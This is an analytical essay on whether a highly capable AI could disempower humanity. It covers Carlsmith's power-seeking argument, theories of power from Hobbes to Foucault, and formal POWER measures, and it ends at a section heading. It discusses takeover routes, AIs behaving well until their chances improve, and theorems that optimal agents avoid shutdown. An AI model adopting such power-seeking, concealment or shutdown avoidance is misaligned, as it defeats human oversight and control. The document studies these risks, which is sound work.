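# Power, intelligence and numbers: whether a highly capable AI would prevail over many humans

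## The step from being more capable to getting one's way

AI safety researchers have long debated whether AI systems could take control of the world from humans. Many arguments that AI could do so start by comparing abilities. They conclude that if engineers build a system that plans, persuades and does science better than any person alive, that system will decide what happens next instead of humanity. This conclusion may not follow even if the comparison is right, because the system would face several billion people together, along with their governments, armies and machines.

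Distinguishing between capability, resources, power and outcomes makes the question easier to handle. Capability is how well an agent performs tasks when it has the chance, whatever its position in the world. Intelligence is the cognitive part of capability, such as prediction, planning and problem solving. Resources are what an agent can use to get results, such as money, weapons, computing power, votes or followers. Power is also an ability, but it depends on the agent's position. An agent has power-to if it can bring about a range of outcomes, and power-over if it can get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Outcomes are what actually happens.

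An economist who advises a finance minister may understand the tax system better than anyone in government, while the minister understands it rather badly. The adviser has the capability, but the minister has the resources (a budget, a staff, a vote in cabinet) and the power, because officials carry out an order the minister signs and would ignore the same order from the adviser. The adviser can gain influence only through the minister, who must be willing to listen and to keep listening after the first piece of advice that turns out badly. The minister can also end the arrangement at any time.

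Having power is also different from getting the outcome one wants. The minister may push a reform through, only for a recession to undo it. The adviser may see a favourite policy become law without having had any power over the matter, because the minister wanted it all along.

Cases like this are common, and Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that physicists do not run the world. But a human adviser works at human speed in one ministry, while an AI adviser could work in every ministry at once, and the ministers might come to sign whatever it drafted.

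### The argument from power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out a detailed version of the case for worry about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those objectives.

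Carlsmith built the argument from six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The short labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of the argument.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% |
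| 2. Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
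| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, and he asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

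The premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, including power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Agents with very different aims therefore have a reason to acquire them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

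Thorstad objects that agents will not necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful to them. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent can also pursue some power, as anyone who expects a salary does, without pursuing enough to ruin everyone else. The argument for catastrophe requires that many intelligent agents be likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish this. His dispute with Carlsmith is mostly about what AI systems will try to do. Even if Carlsmith is right about that, it remains an open question whether they would succeed.

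This section is about the fifth premise, which addresses that further question. By disempowerment, Carlsmith means that nearly all humans permanently lose power, so a company or country losing influence to an AI does not count. If the other five probabilities stay the same, setting this one to 100 percent raises the overall probability to about 13 percent, and setting it to 10 percent lowers the overall probability to a little over 1 percent.

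Carlsmith's 40 percent is the chance that power-seeking systems go on to disempower humanity after they have already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Because it assumes that damage has already happened, it is not the overall chance that a highly capable AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith thought that damage on that scale was very different from the loss of everything and did not have to lead to it, especially if AI improved gradually. But he also thought that a civilisation which had let things go that far would be in a dire position.

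### The chain from capability to loss of control

Writers on AI disagree about how large the gap is between capability and power. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded the discussion, and they split intelligence into capability and power. The commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this gap as the central disagreement. People who expect superintelligence more or less assume that a more capable model is a more powerful one, so they concentrate on how to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make that assumption, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

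The gap is not only a sceptic's point. Carlsmith, who is far from sharing their outlook, called the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". Written out in full, and on the assumption that the AI does seek power, the step looks like this:

1. The AI is more capable than humans.
2. It can turn that capability into resources and influence.
3. Humans do not combine effectively against it.
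4. What the AI gains, humanity loses.
5. Therefore, humans lose control.

Each link can fail while the others hold. An AI might exceed every human at science but have no way to act on what it knows. It might gather money and followers but then face a coalition strong enough to contain it. Or it might become very influential while humans keep as much say over their own affairs as before.

Whether an AI is more capable depends on whom it is compared with. Carlsmith compared it with the best individual humans on some set of tasks. He stated explicitly that outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not mean outperforming the best human groups using the best available technology, which by then would include AI systems that do what their users want. He also warned against moving from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable", since a system could fall anywhere in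 between. An AI could therefore be more capable than any individual person but less capable than a large company or a state.

Bales and colleagues give three reasons why power-seeking systems might obtain power. The systems might be so good at useful tasks, such as developing weapons or trading on the stock market, that they could acquire the resources they need. They might become very numerous, since software is easy to copy, and together hold a great deal of power if they cooperated. Or humans might hand power over to them, as a military would if it let AI control its drones. Only the first reason fits the usual picture of a genius outwitting everyone. Large numbers can make up for a modest advantage in ability, and a handover requires only that people find the systems useful. An argument that no single AI could outwit humanity would therefore not rule out the second or third possibility.

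Every route has obstacles, and Carlsmith discusses many of them. More computing power would let an AI run more copies of itself, but someone has to make the chips, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. How much an AI could achieve by hacking depends on the defences at the time, which may use AI too. A system that could make great progress in a poorly defended world might therefore make none in a well defended one.

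How well humans would work together is harder to judge because the historical evidence is mixed. Carlsmith thought it plausible that AI systems would steal money or seize infrastructure, that humans would contain them, and that governments and companies would then recall products, write new rules and perhaps agree on large-scale bans. He cited the retreat from nuclear power in countries like the United States after well-known accidents, and the general avoidance of human cloning, as signs that people can hold back from a technology. His counterexample was climate change, which was still getting worse more than thirty years after scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. He expected AI to resemble climate change at least in that many actors, some of them reckless, would be able to do harm.

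AIs may also have trouble coordinating. Carlsmith did not assume a single AI, and many systems with different goals might compete with one another as well as with humans. That competition would not necessarily protect humans. Carlsmith observed that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have still lost out. Humans could also enlist some AIs to restrain others, and in a 2025 essay Carlsmith placed much of his hope of avoiding a single dominant AI on the presence of other powerful AIs. But humans would then depend on the AIs doing the restraining, and would be in serious danger if those AIs teamed up with the system they were restraining or if each of them separately stopped taking instructions.

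An AI's gain most clearly leads to humanity's loss when both want the same things. Bales and colleagues describe AIs that compete with humans for resources, or that disempower humans to stop them from interfering. But an AI can also gain power peacefully, for instance by selling goods and services that people want, and each sale may leave the buyer better off. Carlsmith also considered settlements in which humans share power with AI systems they cannot dislodge. He doubted that these would last, because a system with long-term goals that had already seized some power would have reasons to seize more.

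An AI's chance of success also affects whether it would try. Carlsmith conceded in the 2025 essay that he had earlier left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", since an incentive to seek power is only one consideration among several. His example was an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, would want the money if she had to live on the run, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. If success were nearly certain, the fear would hardly matter. If she also had many ways to steal, she could choose one that troubled her conscience less.

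Much of the older literature on AI risk assumes that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to achieve complete world domination. If takeover is also very easy, even a mild preference for having taken over may be enough to motivate an attempt. Without such a lead, an AI that is fairly satisfied with its situation and has something to lose may do better by carrying on with its work. Effective human resistance would therefore make takeover attempts less likely to happen and less likely to succeed. It could also make them harder to anticipate. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail, and that a system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, until its chances improved. Humans would then see fewer of the failed attempts that might move them to organise.

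## What social theorists mean by power

The distinction between power-to and power-over comes from a long argument among philosophers and social scientists about what power is. Some define power as the means to get what one wants, some as winning conflicts, and some as preventing conflicts from arising. Others deny that one person can have power. Researchers who use different definitions can reach opposite conclusions about who is powerful in the same town in the same year.

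The steel town of Gary, Indiana, is a good case for comparing these views of power. US Steel built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, but the town's air was badly polluted. East Chicago, a neighbouring city with equally dirty air and a similar population, acted to clean up its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. The political scientist Matthew Crenson, who studied both cities, attributed much of the delay to US Steel, although the company had hardly done anything. Its reputation was enough to keep people from raising the issue for years. When campaigners pressed the company for its position, executives agreed that air pollution was terrible and took no side.

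The political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) uses Crenson's study as his main example in *Power*, which reprints his 1974 essay with later chapters that correct it. Crenson compared Gary, where US Steel was dominant, with East Chicago, which had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked. But Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power.

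### Means, resistance and probabilities

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The means may be natural, such as strength, prudence or eloquence, or they may be things like riches, reputation and friends, which help a person acquire more. The definition does not require an opponent, so a castaway with a fishing net has power in this sense.

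Most of Hobbes's examples, however, depend on how other people respond. Riches are power if their owner is generous, because generosity wins friends and servants, but a rich miser only attracts envy. A reputation for power is power because it attracts people who need protection. Hobbes thought the sciences gave little power, because only people who know some science can recognise it in others. A reputation for prudence gives more power, because people willingly let a prudent leader govern them.

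By this definition US Steel had a great deal of power in Gary, and its reputation was part of that power. But Hobbes thought the greatest human power is that of many people who have agreed to unite, as they do in a state. He argued that the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. The residents of Gary could have united against US Steel in the same way, but for years they did not.

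The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship will be able to "carry out his own will despite resistance", in the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). The definition doesn't require anyone to actually resist. The German wording, which the political philosopher Hannah Arendt quotes in a footnote to *On Violence* (1969), is *auch gegen Widerstand*, or "even against resistance". US Steel therefore had power in Weber's sense if it would probably have won a fight over air pollution, whether or not anyone started one. Groups can have this kind of power as well as individuals, since another version of the definition, in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, covers "a man or a number of men".

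Later events in Gary suggest that the probability was high but well short of certainty. The town eventually passed a pollution law, largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped in. Even then, according to Crenson, US Steel decisively influenced its contents.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to make the idea precise enough to measure. A has power over B, he proposed, to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". Someone who stands on a street corner and orders American drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all do as he says, because they were going to do it anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off a road they meant to stay on does have power over them. Dahl expressed the difference as a subtraction, where x is something B might do:

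M = (probability that B does x if A acts) − (probability that B does x if A does not act)

His example was a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100. Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, M, is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat made no difference, M would be zero. M can also be negative, as when a boy who would otherwise stay at home on Saturday goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

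The figure applies only to a particular act and a particular response. Dahl could almost certainly get ten students to attend an exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no way to decide who had more power, because there is no set way to weigh the number of people, the kind of behaviour and the change in probability against one another.

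Dahl's formula can also understate power that rests on fear, as in Gary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the town council would have shelved a pollution law 95 times in 100 if US Steel had objected and 90 times in 100 if it had kept quiet. The formula would then put the company's power at only 0.05, because fear of the company already accounts for most of the 90. A better comparison would be with a similar town that no single company dominates. If that town would have shelved the law 20 times in 100, the difference is 0.75. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago follows roughly this reasoning, but it departs from Dahl's formula, which measures the effect of something A does.

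Dahl's best-known research had the same blind spot. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, he examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, and counted whose proposals succeeded and whose failed. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. A researcher using this method in Gary in the early 1950s would have found no decisions on air pollution to count, and so no victories for US Steel. Lukes points out that the method is narrower than Dahl's definition of power, which does not require an open conflict or even a formal decision.

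### Issues that never come up

Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that researchers who looked only at decisions were neglecting one "face" of power. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In a later book, they explained that a demand could be blocked in this way at any stage. People may never voice it, officials may keep it from the body that could act on it, or it may become law but nobody carries it out.

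They used the word "power" itself more strictly, to mean that A and B disagree about values or about what to do, and B gives way for fear that A will take away something B values more than resisting. They illustrated this with a sentry who points a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun is irrelevant, and the sentry has authority but has not used power. If a saboteur charges the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force rather than power, because the order failed. If a man who wants to die walks on so that the sentry will shoot him, the man has exercised power over the sentry by leaving him to choose between firing and disgrace.

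Officials in Gary could have kept quiet about the smoke for different reasons. An official who feared that US Steel would cut jobs was subject to its power. One who deferred to the company out of admiration was under its influence, and one who found its position reasonable was accepting its authority. Bachrach and Baratz would have said that an official who went along with everyone else, without noticing that there was a choice, was being manipulated. The frightened official is not a clear case of power, because Bachrach and Baratz required that the person under threat know what the other side wants, and US Steel avoided saying what it wanted.

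They also warned against inferring power from a record of success. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will win every vote without having any power over it.

Defenders of Dahl's approach replied that nobody can study what does not happen. The political scientist Nelson Polsby wrote that every event has infinitely many alternatives, and that an outsider who decides which of them matter will tend to find whatever he was looking for. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), in the American Political Science Review, argues more narrowly that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate issues that someone covertly suppressed from issues that the system's general bias kept out. Lukes answered Polsby that a thing may exist even if it is hard to detect. He added that detecting it was not so hard in Gary, because East Chicago gave good evidence of what a similar population would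 do where no single company dominated.

Lukes had a different criticism of Bachrach and Baratz. They looked for grievances that had not reached the political system, and where they found none, they presumed that people agreed with the way things were. A resident of Gary who had come to see smoke as a natural part of life would have had no grievance for them to find. Lukes thought that shaping what people want could be the most effective use of power, since it prevents conflict. The mass media, control of information and the way people are brought up could all do this without brainwashing.

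In the 1974 essay he defined power to cover such cases. A uses power over B whenever A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests, whether or not B is aware of it. B's interests are what B would choose if B could choose relatively freely and independently of A. Anyone who claims that A has used such power has to show that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and how A prevented it.

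The Gary case meets the first requirement fairly easily, since most people would rather not breathe polluted air. Lukes added that this assumes cleaning the air would not have put residents out of work. If it would have, their interests conflicted, and their silence might have been a choice they would have stood by.

Cases such as caste in India are harder to judge. Members of a low caste may appear to accept their place, but an outsider who says they have been misled may only be showing his own prejudices. Lukes looked for evidence in what people did when they saw a way out. Low castes often adopted the customs of the Brahmins in order to rise, although in theory the system forbade it, and Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered them equality. He conceded that such evidence is always indirect and never conclusive. The anthropologist James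 Scott has drawn the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that subordinate people are always resisting, openly or in secret, so the willing submission that interests Lukes hardly exists.

Lukes also tied power to responsibility. Saying that US Steel exercised power over the town implies that it could have acted differently. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists do not know of the danger, as long as they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that kind of power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

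### Power as an ability

Lukes later decided that his definition had been a mistake. He wrote that power is a capacity, which someone can have without ever using it. Power can also benefit other people, so the prosperity that US Steel brought to Gary is evidence of the company's power, just as the smoke is.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin had reached a similar view from etymology. "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able", and she concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher Peter Morriss developed this view at length in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. He argued that power is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

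Morriss identified two mistakes that people make when they forget this. The first, the exercise fallacy, is to suppose that power exists only while someone is using it. A researcher who concluded that US Steel had no power in Gary because it took no action would be making this mistake. Bachrach and Baratz made it when they wrote that a power relationship exists only if one party actually gives way to the other. The sentry who could not stop the saboteur could still stop nearly everyone else who came to the gate.

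The vehicle fallacy is to equate power with the resources that produce it. US Steel's payroll helped make it powerful in Gary, but a company with an equally large payroll might have had much less say in East Chicago, where residents could work for other steelmakers. Bachrach and Baratz recognized this fallacy, though they fell into the other one. They suspected that the United States had made this mistake in the Chinese civil war when it supplied Chiang Kai-shek's government with large quantities of arms, as if the arms themselves were power. Dahl, too, called resources the "base" of power and described the base as inert until someone exploits it. Hobbes's "present means" comes close to the fallacy, although his remark about the rich miser suggests that he saw the difficulty. The fallacy is particularly tempting in the study of war because soldiers and tanks are easy to count.

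Both mistakes are easy to make because researchers can't observe an ability directly. They have to infer what someone could do from things they can observe, such as a victory or a bank balance. These are good evidence of power, but they are not the power itself.

Some social scientists have concluded that the concept of an invisible ability is no use to them. The French sociologist Bruno Latour proposed giving up the notion of power because it only names what needs explaining. Saying that US Steel got its way because it was powerful is like the explanation given by Molière's doctor, that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". This is a fair point about explanation. Crenson's study is informative because it describes how the company's reputation affected what other people expected, and adding that the company was powerful explains nothing more.

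But Lukes, following Morriss, lists three other uses for the concept. People need to know who could help or harm them, and for this purpose the powerful are the people the CIA would want to bribe, as Brian Barry put it. They also need to know whom to hold responsible, since someone who could not have prevented a disaster has an excuse. And they want to judge societies by how much power the members have and who is subject to whom.

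Judging societies shows the difference between being unable to get what one needs and being under someone else's control. Morriss insisted that people can suffer one without the other. In many large cities, people on ordinary incomes cannot afford decent housing because of the separate decisions of thousands of buyers, lenders, developers and planners. They lack power-to, although perhaps nobody has power over them. Lukes partly agreed, but added that politicians who could fix the problem and do not are powerful, and answerable for it.

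Theorists still disagree about how power-over relates to power-to. The philosopher Amy Allen and, in his later work, Lukes treat power-over as one kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will on others. Pitkin thought the two were different concepts and that a single theory could not cover both.

### Power that belongs to a group, or to nobody

Pitkin and Morriss allow that one person can be powerful. Arendt did not. She complained that political scientists used five words almost interchangeably, and she gave each of them its own meaning:

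- Power is "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together.
- Strength belongs to a single person or thing, and a large enough number of people can always overcome it.
- Force should refer only to the energy of natural or social movements, as in "the force of circumstances".
- Authority is unquestioning recognition by those who obey, without coercion or persuasion. A father can lose it by beating his child or by arguing with him.
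- Violence depends on implements, which multiply a person's natural strength.

Power in Arendt's sense is power-with, the ability people have only when they act together. She wrote that its most extreme form is "All against One", while the most extreme form of violence is "One against All", which is impossible without weapons. Even a tyrant needs helpers, and although a government nearly always has far better weapons than its people, this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey orders. Once they stop, the weapons may change hands within hours, as they did in the Hungarian revolution. Étienne de La Boétie, David Hume and Gene Sharp made related arguments about rulers' dependence on obedience.

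Arendt thought that united people can still lose, because violence can destroy power even though it cannot create it. If Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, she wrote, the result would have been a massacre. She thought that only the development of robot soldiers might change the basic advantage of power over violence, because they would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased.

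By Arendt's definition, the executives of US Steel in Gary had no power of their own. They were "in power" only because a great many people kept working for the company and carrying out its decisions, and those people together did have power. The residents who disliked the smoke had none as long as they did not act together. Arendt described something similar in universities, where a handful of students could disrupt a lecture because the majority, who wanted it to go ahead, only looked on and so became the minority's latent ally.

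It is less clear whether she thought an unorganised majority has unused power or no power at all. She wrote that a minority can have much more "potential power" than its numbers suggest, which implies that power can exist unused. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she wrote elsewhere that power vanishes the moment people disperse. If she meant that literally, she committed something like the exercise fallacy.

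The more common objection is that Arendt's account leaves out domination. Lukes complained that defining power as only the ability to act together hides the fact that some people exercise it over others, which he considered the main reason for studying power. He made the same complaint about the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who connected power with the pursuit of collective goals. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Arendt's definition excludes strategic power, in which people impose their will on others.

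Arendt did discuss domination. She observed that slaves always outnumbered their masters, and argued that slavery lasted because the masters were organised and stood together. This explains slavery better than the masters' weapons alone, and it shows that people can act in concert to oppress others. The objection is more damaging in a case like Gary, where the pressure on residents came from their dependence on one employer. None of Arendt's terms describes this pressure well. It was not violence, because nobody used weapons, and it was not authority, at least for the residents who resented the company.

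She could not have adopted Lukes's solution either. She thought torture or starvation could manipulate people and organised misinformation could shape their opinions, but she denied that advertising, television or other "hidden persuaders" could manipulate people in a free society. If she was right, residents who did not object to the smoke probably had their own reasons.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault described power as something nobody owns, a multitude of relations running through everyday practices in schools, clinics, workplaces and prisons. His most famous example was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which the inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, so they learn to behave as if one always is and end up supervising themselves. In Foucault's account, people also become who they are through this kind of power, as they learn what counts as normal, healthy or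 respectable.

This kind of study of Gary would focus less on the company's executives and more on how people learned to be steelworkers, what doctors treated as an ordinary cough, and why complaining seemed disloyal. It would treat the executives as shaped by the same habits, and US Steel as one of the places where power operated rather than as the owner of that power.

But Foucault also said that talk of structures of power makes sense only if "certain persons exercise power over others", which is much closer to Weber's view. Many readers have taken from him the stronger idea that power is everywhere and that nobody can escape domination or reason independently of it. Lukes values Foucault's research but thinks this idea comes more from his rhetoric than from the substance of that research.

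If nobody holds power, it is also hard to say who should answer for its effects. Lukes calls an outcome an exercise of power only if some person or group could have acted differently. But Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody" and considered it the most tyrannical form of rule, because no one can be made to answer for what is done.

### Whether the disagreement can be settled

In 1974 Lukes claimed that the disagreement would never end, because power is an "essentially contested concept". The phrase comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who used it for concepts whose proper use people will inevitably keep disputing. Lukes argued that any definition of power must separate important effects on people from trivial ones, and that this requires a value judgement. His own definition depends on people's interests. A liberal who takes interests to be whatever people say they prefer will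 find power in fewer places than a radical who thinks that an unjust system can distort preferences. People who agree on all the facts about Gary could therefore still disagree about where power lay. In his later chapters Lukes added that the choice of definition can itself help the powerful, if it hides how they operate.

Morriss and the political theorists Mark Haugaard and Thomas Wartenberg are among those who reject the claim. Morriss thinks people who seem to disagree about power are often just asking different questions. An intelligence agency that wants to know whom to bribe needs different information from a democrat worried about how a society works, and neither has to be wrong. Haugaard suggests judging each conception by how well it does the job its author needs it for. "Power" might also be like "game", Wittgenstein's example of a word that covers many activities with no single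 feature in common. Lukes grants that each of these explanations has some merit.

Separating the questions removes much of the disagreement about Gary. US Steel won few open battles over air pollution in the early 1950s, it could probably have won most such battles, and the residents could have done more if they had organised. Dahl, Weber and Arendt can all accept those three statements, and would differ mainly over which one to call "power".

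The resident who never objected to the smoke is a different case. A liberal in Lukes's sense will take her at her word and conclude that nobody had power over her on this subject. Lukes would ask how she came to feel that way and whether she would still feel it if she knew more and depended less on the company. Evidence about how people like her behaved in other towns could reduce their disagreement, but to resolve it they would also have to agree on whether something can be bad for a person who does not mind it.

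## How writers on AI define and measure power

Researchers who worry about power-seeking AI need a definition of power that works for an agent whose aims nobody knows yet. In a footnote, Carlsmith defined power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. He also suggested thinking of it as the number of options an agent has. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others is more likely to be able to reach a good one if it has more options. Carlsmith thought "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

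What counts as power in this sense depends on the environment. Carlsmith's example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then began bringing the ramp into their room first and locking it there, although they had no direct use for it.

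Carlsmith acknowledged that power is useful "almost by definition" if one defines it this way. It is less obvious that control over people, which is what would make an AI dangerous, is useful for most goals. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, approach this question by separating three meanings of "power":

- Resource control is the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The US president has a great deal of it.
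- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens. A traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of it than one who can't, and so does a chess player who controls the centre of the board.
- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve a wide range of goals. It matters to an observer who does not know which goal the agent has, and it is close to what Carlsmith meant.

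An agent can have one kind of power without the others. The presidency would not help someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press, and Levinstein and Rushing note that many people who would gladly take an easy $10 million would avoid becoming president. They expect a capable AI with a distant goal to seek goal-robust power. Whether it would also seek resource control depends on the goal and on what else the AI can do. For example, an agent that wants 100,000 Twitter followers could get famous, pay people to follow it, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow it. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 percent.

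Other writers start from the people subject to power. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, focuses mainly on power-over, which he describes as the ability to shape other people's lives. Alice can shape Bob's life by directly making it better or worse, by changing his options, or by changing what he believes and wants. Lazar's notion is broader than Dahl's, because if Alice breaks Bob's arm she has exercised power over him even if he then does nothing differently. Lazar measures Alice's power by how much she can affect Bob, how much of his life she can affect, and how many people she can affect. Small effects on many people can add up to a large one. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a percent may decide the election.

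Lazar also asks when an AI system has power itself and when it is only a tool. He thinks a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with such power. They may be less clear than he suggests, because their developers can retrain or withdraw them.

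*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts Weber's definition, taking power to be an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An AI company that merely earned huge profits would not meet this definition. The actor in their scenarios is usually a government or company that controls AI, whereas Carlsmith was concerned with AI that nobody controls.

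### A formula for having options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of having options into a formula. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which takes it to another state, possibly with some element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and these numbers stand for the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues write their measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

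POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state.
- γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1.
- V*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it starts from s and always acts in the best possible way.
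- E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average reward per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent in state s must choose one of k end states and stay there permanently. Each end state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward and collect it at every later step. With discounting, those rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ) times the reward for one step, and the factor at the front of the formula cancels that multiplier. POWER is therefore the average value of the highest of k of these random rewards, which is k/(k + 1). It is 1/2 with one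 end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Each extra option adds less than the one before, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more POWER for most reward functions. In their sense, one state has more options than another if everything the agent could do from the second has a counterpart among the things it could do from the first. To see what "most" means, suppose that going left leads to end state A, while going right gives a choice between B and C. If A is worth 1 and the others nothing, left is better. If the 1 is at B or C instead, right is better, so right is better in two of the three possible assignments. The theorem guarantees that, whatever the rewards are, the side with more options is better in at least as many assignments as the other side.

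They used a related result to argue that agents tend to avoid being shut down. Models often represent shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, while staying on keeps many states within reach. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid dying immediately under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

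The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite world, but real AI systems do not act this way. The theorems also count every reassignment of rewards equally, although developers try to choose good ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged. Gaining more POWER is not always worth the trouble, and Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking it would be a detour for most reward functions.

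### When other people can respond

A human who can close off some of the agent's options changes the result. Suppose that there are three end states, as before, and a human can close two of them before the agent chooses. The agent's average reward then depends on what the human does:

| What the human does | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|
| Closes nothing | 3/4 |
| Closes two end states at random | 1/2 |
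| Knows the agent's goal and leaves its favourite open | 3/4 |
| Knows the agent's goal and leaves its least favourite open | 1/4 |

With a hostile human who knows the agent's goal, extra end states make the agent worse off. If there are ten end states and the human leaves only the worst one open, the average is 1/11, compared with 10/11 if the human does nothing. The original formula works only for the first two rows of the table, where it can treat the human as part of the environment, because in the last two the human's response depends on what the agent wants.

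In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, defines a player's power as the highest reward the player can expect given how the other players will behave, averaged over the goals the player might have. The other players might all help the player, all sabotage the player, or each do what is best for themselves.

Stavrianos proved that when one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' total power is lowest when each is playing a best response to the others. Two beginners at chess may both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes that the other could exploit. As they improve, those opportunities disappear. A capable AI might therefore lose power without losing ability, because its opponents have improved.

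### Why power cannot always be ranked

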